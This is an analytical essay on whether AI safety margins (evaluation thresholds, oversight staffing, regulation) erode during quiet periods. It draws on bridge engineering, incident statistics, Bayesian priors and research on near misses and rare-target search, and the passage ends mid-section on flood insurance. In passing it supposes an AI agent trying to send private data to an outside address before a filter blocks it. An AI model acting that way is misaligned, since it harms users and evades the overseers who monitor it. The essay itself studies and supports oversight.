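# Will AI safety margins erode during long periods without serious incidents?

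## What are AI safety margins, and what would their erosion look like?

A safety margin is the gap between the protection in place and the least protection that would keep a risk acceptable. The idea comes from engineering, where designers make structures stronger than the expected load requires because materials vary and forecasts can be wrong. AI companies and the governments that regulate them keep looser margins. They set alarms to go off below the level of danger, employ people to watch how systems behave, and write rules meant to take effect before anyone is hurt. If years pass without a disaster, those margins may seem wasteful, and the people who pay for them may let them shrink.

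### A bridge and its margin

Suppose the heaviest traffic expected on a bridge weighs 100 tonnes. Because steel can have flaws and traffic forecasts can be wrong, the engineers accept the risk of collapse only if the bridge can hold at least 150 tonnes, or 1.5 times that load. If it can hold 200 tonnes, its margin is the 50 tonnes above that requirement. If traffic grows to 120 tonnes, the requirement rises to 180 and the margin shrinks to 20. At 134 tonnes, the requirement is 201 and the margin is gone, even though the bridge is as strong as when it opened and may stand for years.

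Something similar happened to the Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis, which opened in 1967 with a design error. MPR News' *NTSB stresses connection between bad design and weight* (2008) reports that some of its gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the members of a truss, were half an inch thick instead of an inch. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) accident report found that a thicker concrete deck raised the bridge's own weight by 13.4 percent in 1977, and that new barriers and railings raised it by 6.1 percent in 1998. On 1 August 2007, while road crews' equipment and gravel stood on the closed lanes, the main span fell into the Mississippi, killing 13 people and injuring 145.

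The NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* attributes the failure to undersized gusset plates, the weight added by earlier renovations, and the traffic and construction loads that day. It also criticises the common practice among officials of leaving gusset plates out of load calculations, which meant that a routine load rating would not have exposed the weakness. The bridge could therefore stand for forty years with a safety margin that was thin from the start and shrank with each renovation.

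### From bridges to AI

For AI, the protection consists of testing, monitoring, security and law, and the load is what the systems can do and how widely people use them. The margin is the protection in place (P) minus the least protection that would keep risk acceptable (R). It can shrink through active loosening, in which P falls because someone lowers a standard, cuts staff or relaxes a rule. It can also shrink through passive erosion, in which P stays the same but R rises because AI systems become more capable or more widely used.

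A bridge engineer can calculate R in tonnes, but nobody can do the equivalent for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field. Companies have not specified R for themselves either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety rules against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could check.

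Those published rules are called frontier safety frameworks. In them, a company states how it will test its most capable ("frontier") models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first framework to September of that year. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea with METR, explains that if a company has declared it unsafe to train a model with capabilities X unless safeguards Y are in place, it has a strong reason to get Y ready in time. X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards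 were inadequate for its models' capabilities (Anthropic, 2023).

### Three margins

**Evaluation thresholds.** A company cannot test a growing model every day, so it needs a warning before the model becomes dangerous. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level to leave what it calls a safety buffer. The first version, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

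Faster progress can eliminate a safety margin even if the alert threshold, testing schedule and staff stay the same. In a hypothetical example, the dangerous level is 100 points, the alert threshold is 80, and the company tests every quarter. If models gain 5 points a quarter, a model that passes at 79 scores 84 at the next test, which triggers the alert 16 points below the dangerous level. If models gain 25 points a quarter, the same model goes from 79 to 104 and crosses the dangerous level between tests. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the pace of progress makes the buffer inadequate, which leaves the decision to the company.

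A jump in the pace of AI progress is no longer a remote possibility. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly owes much to AI doing the research. Because gains multiply, if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a year at double speed brings about an 81-fold increase. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the decision on the models it expects and on its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have reached the threshold. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve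 safety*).

The margin in **oversight effort and staffing** covers the people and tools that monitor AI systems in use, and the people with authority to object. If ten reviewers can each check 50 suspicious sessions a day and 400 need checking, the team has room for 100 more. If the company cuts the team to seven, capacity falls to 350 and 50 sessions a day go unchecked, which is active loosening. If the team stays at ten while use of the product triples, 1,200 sessions a day need checking and 700 go unchecked, which is passive erosion and in this case far worse.

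Headcount alone can mislead, because software now does much of the reading. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes automated monitoring of the company's internal use of its models and evaluations of how well that monitoring works. A company might employ fewer reviewers and still catch more problems. Better measures are the share of risky activity that gets checked and the share of real problems that the checks catch. Positions with the power to object are already scarce. Among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Anthropic documented a dedicated executive risk officer.

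**Regulatory stringency** is how much the law requires, of whom, and how firmly the state enforces it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10^26. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites both thresholds as proxies for capability. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and better methods then make training four times as efficient. The next model with the same ability needs only 5 × 10^24 operations, so the European presumption no longer covers it. Growing training budgets have the opposite effect because they bring more models above the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore become looser or stricter without any change in the law.

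### The hypothesis

Here, a serious incident is a publicly known event involving an AI system that causes, or nearly causes, large harm. The threshold for large harm is partly a matter of choice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's 2023 framework referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lower threshold is more useful because the higher one would leave almost nothing to study.

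A quiet period is a stretch of deployment with no serious incident. It may include minor failures and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last remaining safeguard. A near miss that came close to causing large harm and became public counts as a serious incident and ends the quiet period. If only the company knows about it, the period still counts as quiet, and outsiders may be reassured by a record that insiders know is worse than it looks.

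The hypothesis has three parts:

- Quiet causes active loosening, and a longer quiet causes more of it.
- Serious incidents cause tightening.
- The tightening fades as the incident recedes, whether or not the danger has.

Passive erosion can begin even when serious incidents are occurring, because AI capability grows either way. A long period without incidents contributes indirectly, because there are none to prompt anyone to raise the standard.

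At least one AI developer explicitly considers the record of past incidents in its safety decisions. When Google judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable for a model that has reached a critical level, the considerations it lists include "the historical incidence and severity of related events". This seems reasonable, since the presence or absence of past harm is evidence, but it also means that a run of good luck can count in favour of release.

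Economists would call the pattern procyclical, meaning that it amplifies the current trend. The standard example is bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses on loans. In a boom, few borrowers default and lending looks safe, so banks let their capital run low. In the slump that follows, they lose money on loans and must rebuild their capital when money is hardest to raise. A countercyclical rule works against the trend, for example by making banks hold extra capital during credit booms. With AI, protection would fall during quiet periods and rise only after an incident had caused damage.

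### Rival explanations

Margins can shrink during a quiet period for reasons other than the quiet, most obviously competition. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weaker triggers, others come under pressure to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he thinks companies can also push each other to raise standards (Amodei, 2026). Stelling and colleagues add that several frameworks measure risk relative to rivals' models, so one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for the rest. If competition is the cause, loosening should follow rivals' launches and rule changes, and should be as likely a month after an incident as after five calm years. Legal minimum standards that apply to every company should largely stop it.

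If political change drives the erosion, loosening should cluster around elections and changes of government, reach public rules before company practice, and differ between countries over the same incident-free period. If cost drives it, expensive safeguards should be dropped before cheap ones, and some should return when their price falls. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it cited an anti-regulatory climate and requirements too hard to meet alone, but not a lack of incidents (Anthropic, 2026). A company's stated reasons are weak evidence about its motives, but these show that political change and cost are plausible alternative explanations.

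Loosening would also be harmless, or even right, if it reflected better knowledge of the risk. We would then expect standards to tighten in some areas and loosen in others, with published evidence for each change. Better knowledge is not always reassuring. For example, Anthropic reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although longer studies had not shown that it was high.

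The other is justified correction of rules that began too strict. It should happen once or a few times, mostly to the oldest rules, and near misses should not rise afterwards. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic tried to separate correction from competition by allowing a model to move to a lower safety level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, judged the 2026 rewrite more honest than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but raised the concern that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken theirs.

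Behavior after an incident best distinguishes these explanations, though imperfectly. Tighter safety margins fit the hypothesis, but they could also reflect better knowledge, because an incident reveals information about the risk. Later loosening is more informative, because the passage of two years alone gives people no reason to think a dangerous system has become safer. Relaxing an emergency measure is sensible if engineers have fixed the fault, but then there should be an identifiable repair.

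The causes also interact. A long calm makes it politically easier for politicians to cut a rule and harder for a safety team to delay a launch. Causation can run the other way too, because large margins help prevent incidents. The proper test is whether margins loosen more the longer the calm lasts, when competition, politics and cost are similar. AI's history is too short to settle this on its own, so the record of older industries matters.

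### What to watch

Because R is so hard to measure, the practical course is to track changes in P and in the load. Some of this information is public. Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy changes in its safeguards and any missed safety goals, and its August report lists the thresholds it had changed. Less information is available about other companies. Stelling and colleagues found revisions there that came without clear justification, which left outsiders unable to tell adaptation from weakening. Actual practice can also be stricter or looser than the written rules.

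| Margin | Signs of active loosening | Signs of passive erosion | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation thresholds | A company raises the level that triggers safeguards, drops a risk category, or changes "will" to "may" | Models gain more between tests than the distance from alarm to danger | Successive versions of frameworks; risk reports |
| Oversight effort and staffing | Fewer reviewers with no gain in automated checking; a vacant risk-officer post; less time for testing | Suspicious activity grows faster than the capacity to check it | Risk reports; outside audits; staff accounts |
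| Regulatory stringency | A government repeals, delays or narrows a rule, or cuts the enforcement budget | Models as capable as those a fixed line once caught now fall below it | Statutes; agency budgets; enforcement records |

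## How much should a quiet record lower our estimate of the risk?

A quiet period is evidence that the hazard rate, the expected number of serious incidents per unit of time, is low, so some easing of protection can be rational. How much depends on the length of the period, whether the hazard rate stayed constant, and how much the safeguards themselves were reducing it. Depending on the last two, 24 months without an incident can justify either dropping a safeguard or keeping it.

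### The rule of three

If a procedure goes wrong with probability p each time, independently, the chance that it never goes wrong in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians find an upper bound on p by asking how high it could be before a clean record became a 5 percent fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which says that if no events occur in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. For a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication, that bound is about 3 percent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster of their own.

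The same reasoning works for incidents over time. If they occur independently at a constant rate λ (a Poisson process), the chance of none in T months is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound on λ of about 3/T. After 24 quiet months, the bound is 3/24, or 0.125 incidents a month. At that rate, we would expect 1.5 incidents in the next year, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78 percent. So two quiet years are too few to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate that makes an incident next year more likely than not.

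The 78 percent is an upper bound, not a forecast. At a rate of 0.029 incidents a month, there would be a 50 percent chance of 24 quiet months and a 29 percent chance of an incident in the next year. Using the bound as an estimate can badly overstate a risk. Drug regulators want companies to apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can overstate how often some of them occur. A trial of 100 people with no events gives a bound of 3 percent even if the drug is harmless.

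A count of zero also depends on how hard anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how many patients the study followed, for how long, and how thorough its detection methods were. If only half of all serious AI failures come to light, 24 months without a known failure provide only as much information as 12 months with perfect detection, and the upper bound on their rate doubles to 0.25 a month.

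### Adding what people already knew

The rule of three uses only the clean record. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable way to handle a count of zero within classical statistics and argued for Bayesian methods. These methods combine the record with a prior, a distribution that describes what people believed beforehand.

If incidents arrive at a constant monthly rate λ, the convenient prior for λ is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/b, and it is roughly equivalent to having already seen a incidents in b months. The prior density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and the probability of k incidents in T months is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). Multiplying them gives λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with parameters a + k and b + T. If there were no incidents, k is zero and the mean falls from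 a/b to a/(b + T), so the estimate is multiplied by b/(b + T).

A prior of one incident in 12 months (a = 1, b = 12) has a mean of 0.083 incidents a month, or one a year. After 24 quiet months, the mean is 1/36, or 0.028 a month, a third of what it was. After T quiet months, the chance of getting through the next t months without an incident is ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^a, so 24 quiet months lower the chance of at least one incident in the next year from 50 percent to 25 percent. That is a large reduction, and someone who refused to ease any precautions in response would need a reason.

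The size of the reduction depends on how firmly people held the prior. All three priors below have a mean of one incident a year:

| Prior | Estimated rate after 24 quiet months | Chance of an incident in the next year, before the quiet | The same chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (a = 0.5, b = 6) | 0.20 a year | 42% | 15% |
| Middling (a = 1, b = 12) | 0.33 a year | 50% | 25% |
| Firm (a = 4, b = 48) | 0.67 a year | 59% | 46% |

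Nuclear engineers can use firm priors because they have decades of records from many reactors. In a worked example from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the prior for how often a plant loses its outside power supply has parameters a = 1.58 and b = 43.96 years, which give an average of about one event in 28 years. The plant had one such event in 9.2 years, which raises the estimate to about one in 21 years. If those 9.2 years had passed without one, the estimate would have fallen only to about one in 34 years, a reduction of 17 percent.

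Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, so the prior has to be weak, and the choice among weak priors matters a great deal. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several standard priors that are meant to contain no information. After ten trials without a failure, their 95 percent upper bounds on the probability of failure ranged from almost zero to 24 percent. Two analysts could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same short record was reassuring.

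Winkler and his co-authors prefer to state real prior knowledge openly. In their example, 167 patients had received a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject before a scan, without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15 percent. If doctors start from that known risk and are fairly sure that the new agent is less than five times as dangerous, their estimate after the 167 cases is 0.022 percent.

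They also show that a deliberately pessimistic figure can make people less careful. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023 percent. The chance that the baby was ill is 1.8 percent using that upper bound, but 5.3 percent using their own best estimate of the false-positive rate. Similarly, if an AI monitor has been silent for two years, an engineer who assumes the worst about its false-alarm rate could be more likely to dismiss its first alarm.

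Each additional quiet year also lowers the estimate by less. With the middling prior, the first quiet year cuts the estimate by half, the second by a third, and the tenth by 9 percent. If a company eased its protections only because it was learning from the record, we would expect most of the easing early and very little later. Easing them at a steady rate every year is harder to justify by the record.

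### When the hazard grows

Everything so far assumes a constant hazard, which is doubtful for a technology whose measured capabilities are rising fast. Suppose instead that the hazard doubles every six months. If the first half-year of a 24-month quiet period counts as 1 unit of exposure, the whole period contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the next half-year alone contains 16. The quiet record still limits the expected number of incidents over the past 24 months to about 3, but the bound for the next six months is now 3 × 16/15, or 3.2. Under a constant hazard, it would be 3 × 1/4, or 0.75.

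The doubling time is an assumption. Capability is not the same thing as hazard, because better safeguards can offset more dangerous models, and no one has measured how fast the hazard itself is changing. The bound is very sensitive to it:

| Assumed course of the hazard | Exposure over 24 quiet months | Exposure in the next six months | Bound on expected incidents in the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
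| Halves every 12 months | 2.6 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Constant | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 5.3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 7.2 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Doubles every six months | 15 | 16 | 3.2 |

If exposure doubles every six months, the bound never falls below 3, however long the quiet record, because each half-year carries slightly more exposure than all the earlier ones combined. After ten quiet half-years, for example, past exposure is 1,023 units and the next half-year carries 1,024.

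A Bayesian estimate gives a similar but less dramatic result. The prior is again the middling one of one incident a year, this time for the hazard at the start of the period. The chance of an incident in the first half-year is 33 percent. After 24 quiet months, the estimate of the starting hazard has fallen by 88 percent, because a hazard growing this fast would probably have caused an incident by then if it had started high. But the hazard is now 16 times its starting level, so the chance of an incident in the next half-year is 48 percent, compared with 14 percent if the hazard were constant. Someone who concluded from two years of calm that the danger had receded would be right if the hazard were constant but wrong if it were growing this fast, and they could not tell which was true from the record of incidents.

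### Records earned under protection

A clean record depends on both how often dangerous situations arise and how well the safeguards stop them. If dangerous situations arise m times a month and the safeguards stop a share s of them, the incident rate is m × (1 − s). Twenty-four months without an incident put an upper bound of 0.125 a month on that rate, but almost no limit on m itself. There could be as many as 1.25 dangerous situations a month if the safeguards stop 90 percent of them, or 12.5 if they stop 99 percent. A company that took the clean record as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary and removed them could raise its incident rate tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

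Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah under a special agreement with the state, had this kind of record. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious incidents after about three months of use, but licensed practitioners were still authorising every renewal. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with the AI's renewal decisions in 91 percent of cases, rising to 97 percent after a second physician had looked. Many of the disputed renewals may have been safe, but the disagreements still provide evidence about what the AI would do on its own, which the absence of serious incidents under full review does not.

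One way to estimate the risk without a protection is to remove it for a small group and see what happens. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* (2013) considers a hospital that is short of heart monitors and moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without them. After six months and 100 such patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 percent. That is too high to be reassuring for cardiac arrest, but it does bound the risk for patients without monitors. A thousand earlier patients who did well with monitors would have been much weaker evidence about that risk.

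### Disasters missing from the record

Short records are least useful for the losses that matter most. If a disaster strikes once in 50 years on average, any two-year period has a 96 percent chance of passing without one. If it strikes once in 500 years, the chance is 99.6 percent. Two quiet years therefore barely help us tell the two rates apart, although one is ten times the other. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 quiet years to show that a disaster happens less than once in a thousand years on average.

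A disaster too rare to appear in a short record can still account for nearly all of the expected harm. If minor failures cost $10 million a year in total and a once-in-50-years disaster would cost $50 billion, the disaster adds $1 billion to the expected annual loss, 100 times as much as the minor failures. Yet most two-year records would contain only the minor failures. People who judge from experience also tend to give rare events too little weight.

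Near misses help us estimate the risk because they are more common than disasters. If one near miss in 100 turns into a disaster, ten near misses in two years imply a disaster about every 20 years, even if none has happened yet. This estimate is only as accurate as the one-in-100 figure, which has to come from an understanding of how the safeguards fail. It also requires companies to find and report their near misses.

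The record can also understate the risk of disasters that would leave nobody to keep one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper mainly about natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. If 1,000 planets each had a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills all observers nine times out of ten, it would strike about 500 planets, and observers would survive on about 50 of them. Observers would then exist on about 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or 9 percent, would have the catastrophe in their past. Anyone who estimated the risk from the history of inhabited planets would get 9 percent instead of the true 50. As the catastrophe becomes more lethal, the historical frequency falls towards zero whatever the real risk.

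The size of the correction for the anthropic shadow is debatable. Survival is more likely where the hazard is low, so survivors who count their survival as evidence can still lower their estimate of the risk somewhat. The anthropic shadow applies only to human extinction or something close to it, and the fact that this hasn't happened yet provides little reassurance. An AI incident that killed 50 people or did $1 billion of damage would leave billions of people to notice it, so the absence of such incidents is ordinary evidence about how often they happen.

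### When easing is justified

It can still be right to reduce protection. Safeguards cost money and delay useful things, and keeping one that is no longer worth its cost leaves less money for others. The decision depends on the points above, as a simple example shows. Suppose that monitoring across the AI industry costs $50 million a month, that a serious incident costs $1 billion, and that the monitoring stops half of all such incidents, so that removing it would double the recorded rate. The monitoring is then worth its cost if the recorded rate is above 0.05 incidents a month.

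The middling prior implies 0.083 incidents a month, so the monitoring prevents $83 million of expected losses each month and is clearly worthwhile. After 24 quiet months with a constant hazard, the estimate falls to 0.028 and the monitoring prevents only $28 million, so dropping it is rational. But if the hazard doubles every six months, the same quiet record gives an estimate of 0.157 a month for the next half-year, and the monitoring prevents $157 million. And if the record is the same and the hazard is constant, but the monitoring stops 90 percent of incidents instead of half, removing it would allow nine more incidents for each one that now happens, adding $250 million a month in expected losses.

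Utah's AI prescribing pilot, for example, has a plan for easing physician review. On 5 October 2026, the state allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with physician review in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, physicians review a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human. To move up a stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse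 events and the state's written approval.

An error-free run of 100 patients would give an upper bound of 3 percent on the risk of serious harm, and a run of 500 would lower it to 0.6 percent. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, so an error-free run through both stages would cover about 600 patients and lower the bound to 0.5 percent. These are weak guarantees, because an AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61 percent chance of getting through 500 patients without an incident.

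The two runs also measure different things. Two doctors stand between the AI and the first 100 patients, so a lack of injuries among them could be due to the doctors rather than the AI. The agreement rate is more useful at that stage, though 95 agreements out of 100 would still be consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 10 percent. In the second stage, the AI prescribes without prior approval, much as it will in the third, so those 500 patients provide far better evidence about the third stage than the first 100 could.

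Several features make the plan defensible despite the small numbers. The AI can choose only from low-risk creams and gels that doctors have used for decades, so the initial estimate of risk is low and the worst likely outcome is limited. The company's medical adviser told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's figure of over 96 percent agreement from clinicians in real cases. The state has long waits and too few health workers, so the plan also has a benefit to weigh against the risk. The easing of physician review can also be reversed. Under the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to full physician review.

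Utah has also corrected a weakness in one of its thresholds. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. If those had been split equally among ten groups of drugs, each group would have had only 25 clean cases, enough to bound its risk at about 11 percent. The office now requires 250 for each group, which lowers the bound to 1.2 percent. The state's Medical Board has raised concerns about how the office supervises the prescribing pilots.

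Lighter review slows learning, even when it is introduced in stages. If Nolla's AI treats 1,000 patients a month in the final stage, physicians will routinely review about 100 of them. If they find no errors in that sample, they can conclude that the rate of unnoticed errors is at most 3 percent, whereas a month of full review without errors would have put it at no more than 0.3 percent. Reviewing every side effect catches the mistakes that patients notice, but not a wrong diagnosis that causes no immediate trouble.

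The record also applies only to the patients and treatments that produced it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla's parent company (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) runs for twelve months and covers only services in the approved proposal. Nolla is exploring birth control prescriptions, and its medical adviser hopes to extend the acne service to patients as young as 13. A record of 500 adults using acne cream without harm would be a reason for modest optimism about either expansion, but the count of clean cases would have to restart from zero.

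## Why do people and organisations relax when nothing goes wrong?

The calculations above show how much a careful observer should relax after a quiet period. Few people do such calculations. They judge a risk by what they have seen of it, and with a rare disaster they have usually seen only a short period in which it didn't happen.

### Odds on paper and odds from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. In the experiment, 100 students at the Technion in Israel made a set of choices for small sums of real money. Half read a description of each option. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could press them as often as they liked to sample the payoffs before making the choice that counted.

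One of the choices resembles a decision about safety. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was accepted by 64 percent of the 25 students who read the odds, compared with 28 percent of the 25 who learned by pressing buttons.

Small samples explain much of the difference. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each option. Someone who tries an option seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up one time in ten. Averaged over the six problems, 78 percent of the students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true odds. When the rare outcome was bad, 92 percent of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that could produce it, compared with 50 percent of those who had seen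 it at least as often as expected.

A student who prefers a button after seven harmless presses is making a reasonable choice, and Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that it explains only part of it. The disagreement affects what would help. If people relax only because their samples are small, showing them a figure such as the rule of three's upper bound should correct their estimates. If they also discount rare events that they have seen at their true frequency, they may ignore the figure.

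People who have read about a risk can therefore see it differently from people who judge it by experience. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read that number and worry, while most doctors have given the vaccine many times and never seen a seizure. A similar difference could arise in an AI company between a safety team that works from written scenarios and a product team that has watched many launches go well.

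### When a near miss feels like a success

A near miss often makes people bolder, even though it shows them a danger that the record of disasters leaves out. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt less at risk, even when the calculated risk gave them no reason to feel safer.

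Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports a later study in which even specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters bought less flood insurance after a near miss, as members of the public did, and some bought none. People who had escaped a hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate from the next one. Near misses may reassure pilots too. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, describes evidence that they judge a close call partly by its outcome, so a poor decision looks better if the plane lands safely.

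The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin in which people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a family whose house escapes a storm untouched may conclude that the house is safe. If a falling tree crushes the family's empty car, they are more likely to think about who might have been in it. Dillon-Merrill (2020) concludes that statistics alone may not persuade people to act, because people with different near-miss experiences evaluate the same facts differently.

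People are sometimes right to be reassured when an incident is averted. If an AI agent tries to send private data to an outside address and a filter blocks it, that is evidence both that the filter works and that the agent attempts such things. How reassuring this is depends on whether the filter would catch the next attempt too. If the agent failed only because the outside server was down, the company has learned about a danger but has no evidence that its protections work.

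### Searching for rare targets

People who watch for danger as a job face another problem, which is that rare targets are easier to miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

Professionals make the same errors. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added scans with known cancers to the ordinary clinical work of breast cancer specialists, and later showed them the same scans in a test where cancers were common. HealthManagement's *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the specialists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the test. People can miss even more when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological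 Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a change in how much evidence searchers needed before they reported a target. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though the smaller studies found bigger shifts, which may mean that journals published striking results more readily. The paper found no reliable change in the searchers' ability to tell a target from a harmless object.

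A higher standard of evidence makes sense if the searcher only wants to minimise errors, because most suspicious shapes in a low-risk queue are harmless. It makes less sense when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening or in monitoring an AI system for sabotage.

Feedback made the shift larger. When targets are rare, searchers who get immediate feedback mostly learn that they were right to report nothing, and they come to expect nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and begin to count milder cases as targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign of this opposite effect in visual search, but the contrast suggests that quiet periods don't necessarily make everyone less attentive. A reviewer who learns within minutes that each alert was false is more likely to stop raising alerts than one who seldom hears the result.

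Planting known targets can help people find rare real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. When the researchers scattered 50 planted targets among 250 real displays and gave feedback on the planted ones, the students found more of the real targets. They also searched for an average of 2.99 seconds before giving up, instead of 2.76. Airports already do something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. But a second experiment by Becker and colleagues suggested that planted targets help mainly with real targets that resemble them, so this method works best against dangers that someone has already imagined.

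### Nine years after a flood

Laboratory experiments last about an hour, but flood insurance records show how people behave over years and with their own money. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined records of US flood insurance policies with 643 major flood disasters over 18 years. US home insurance excludes flood damage, so owners must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for a house that has flooded. The danger was also roughly constant over the period, so a change in demand should mostly reflect a change in what owners believed about the risk.

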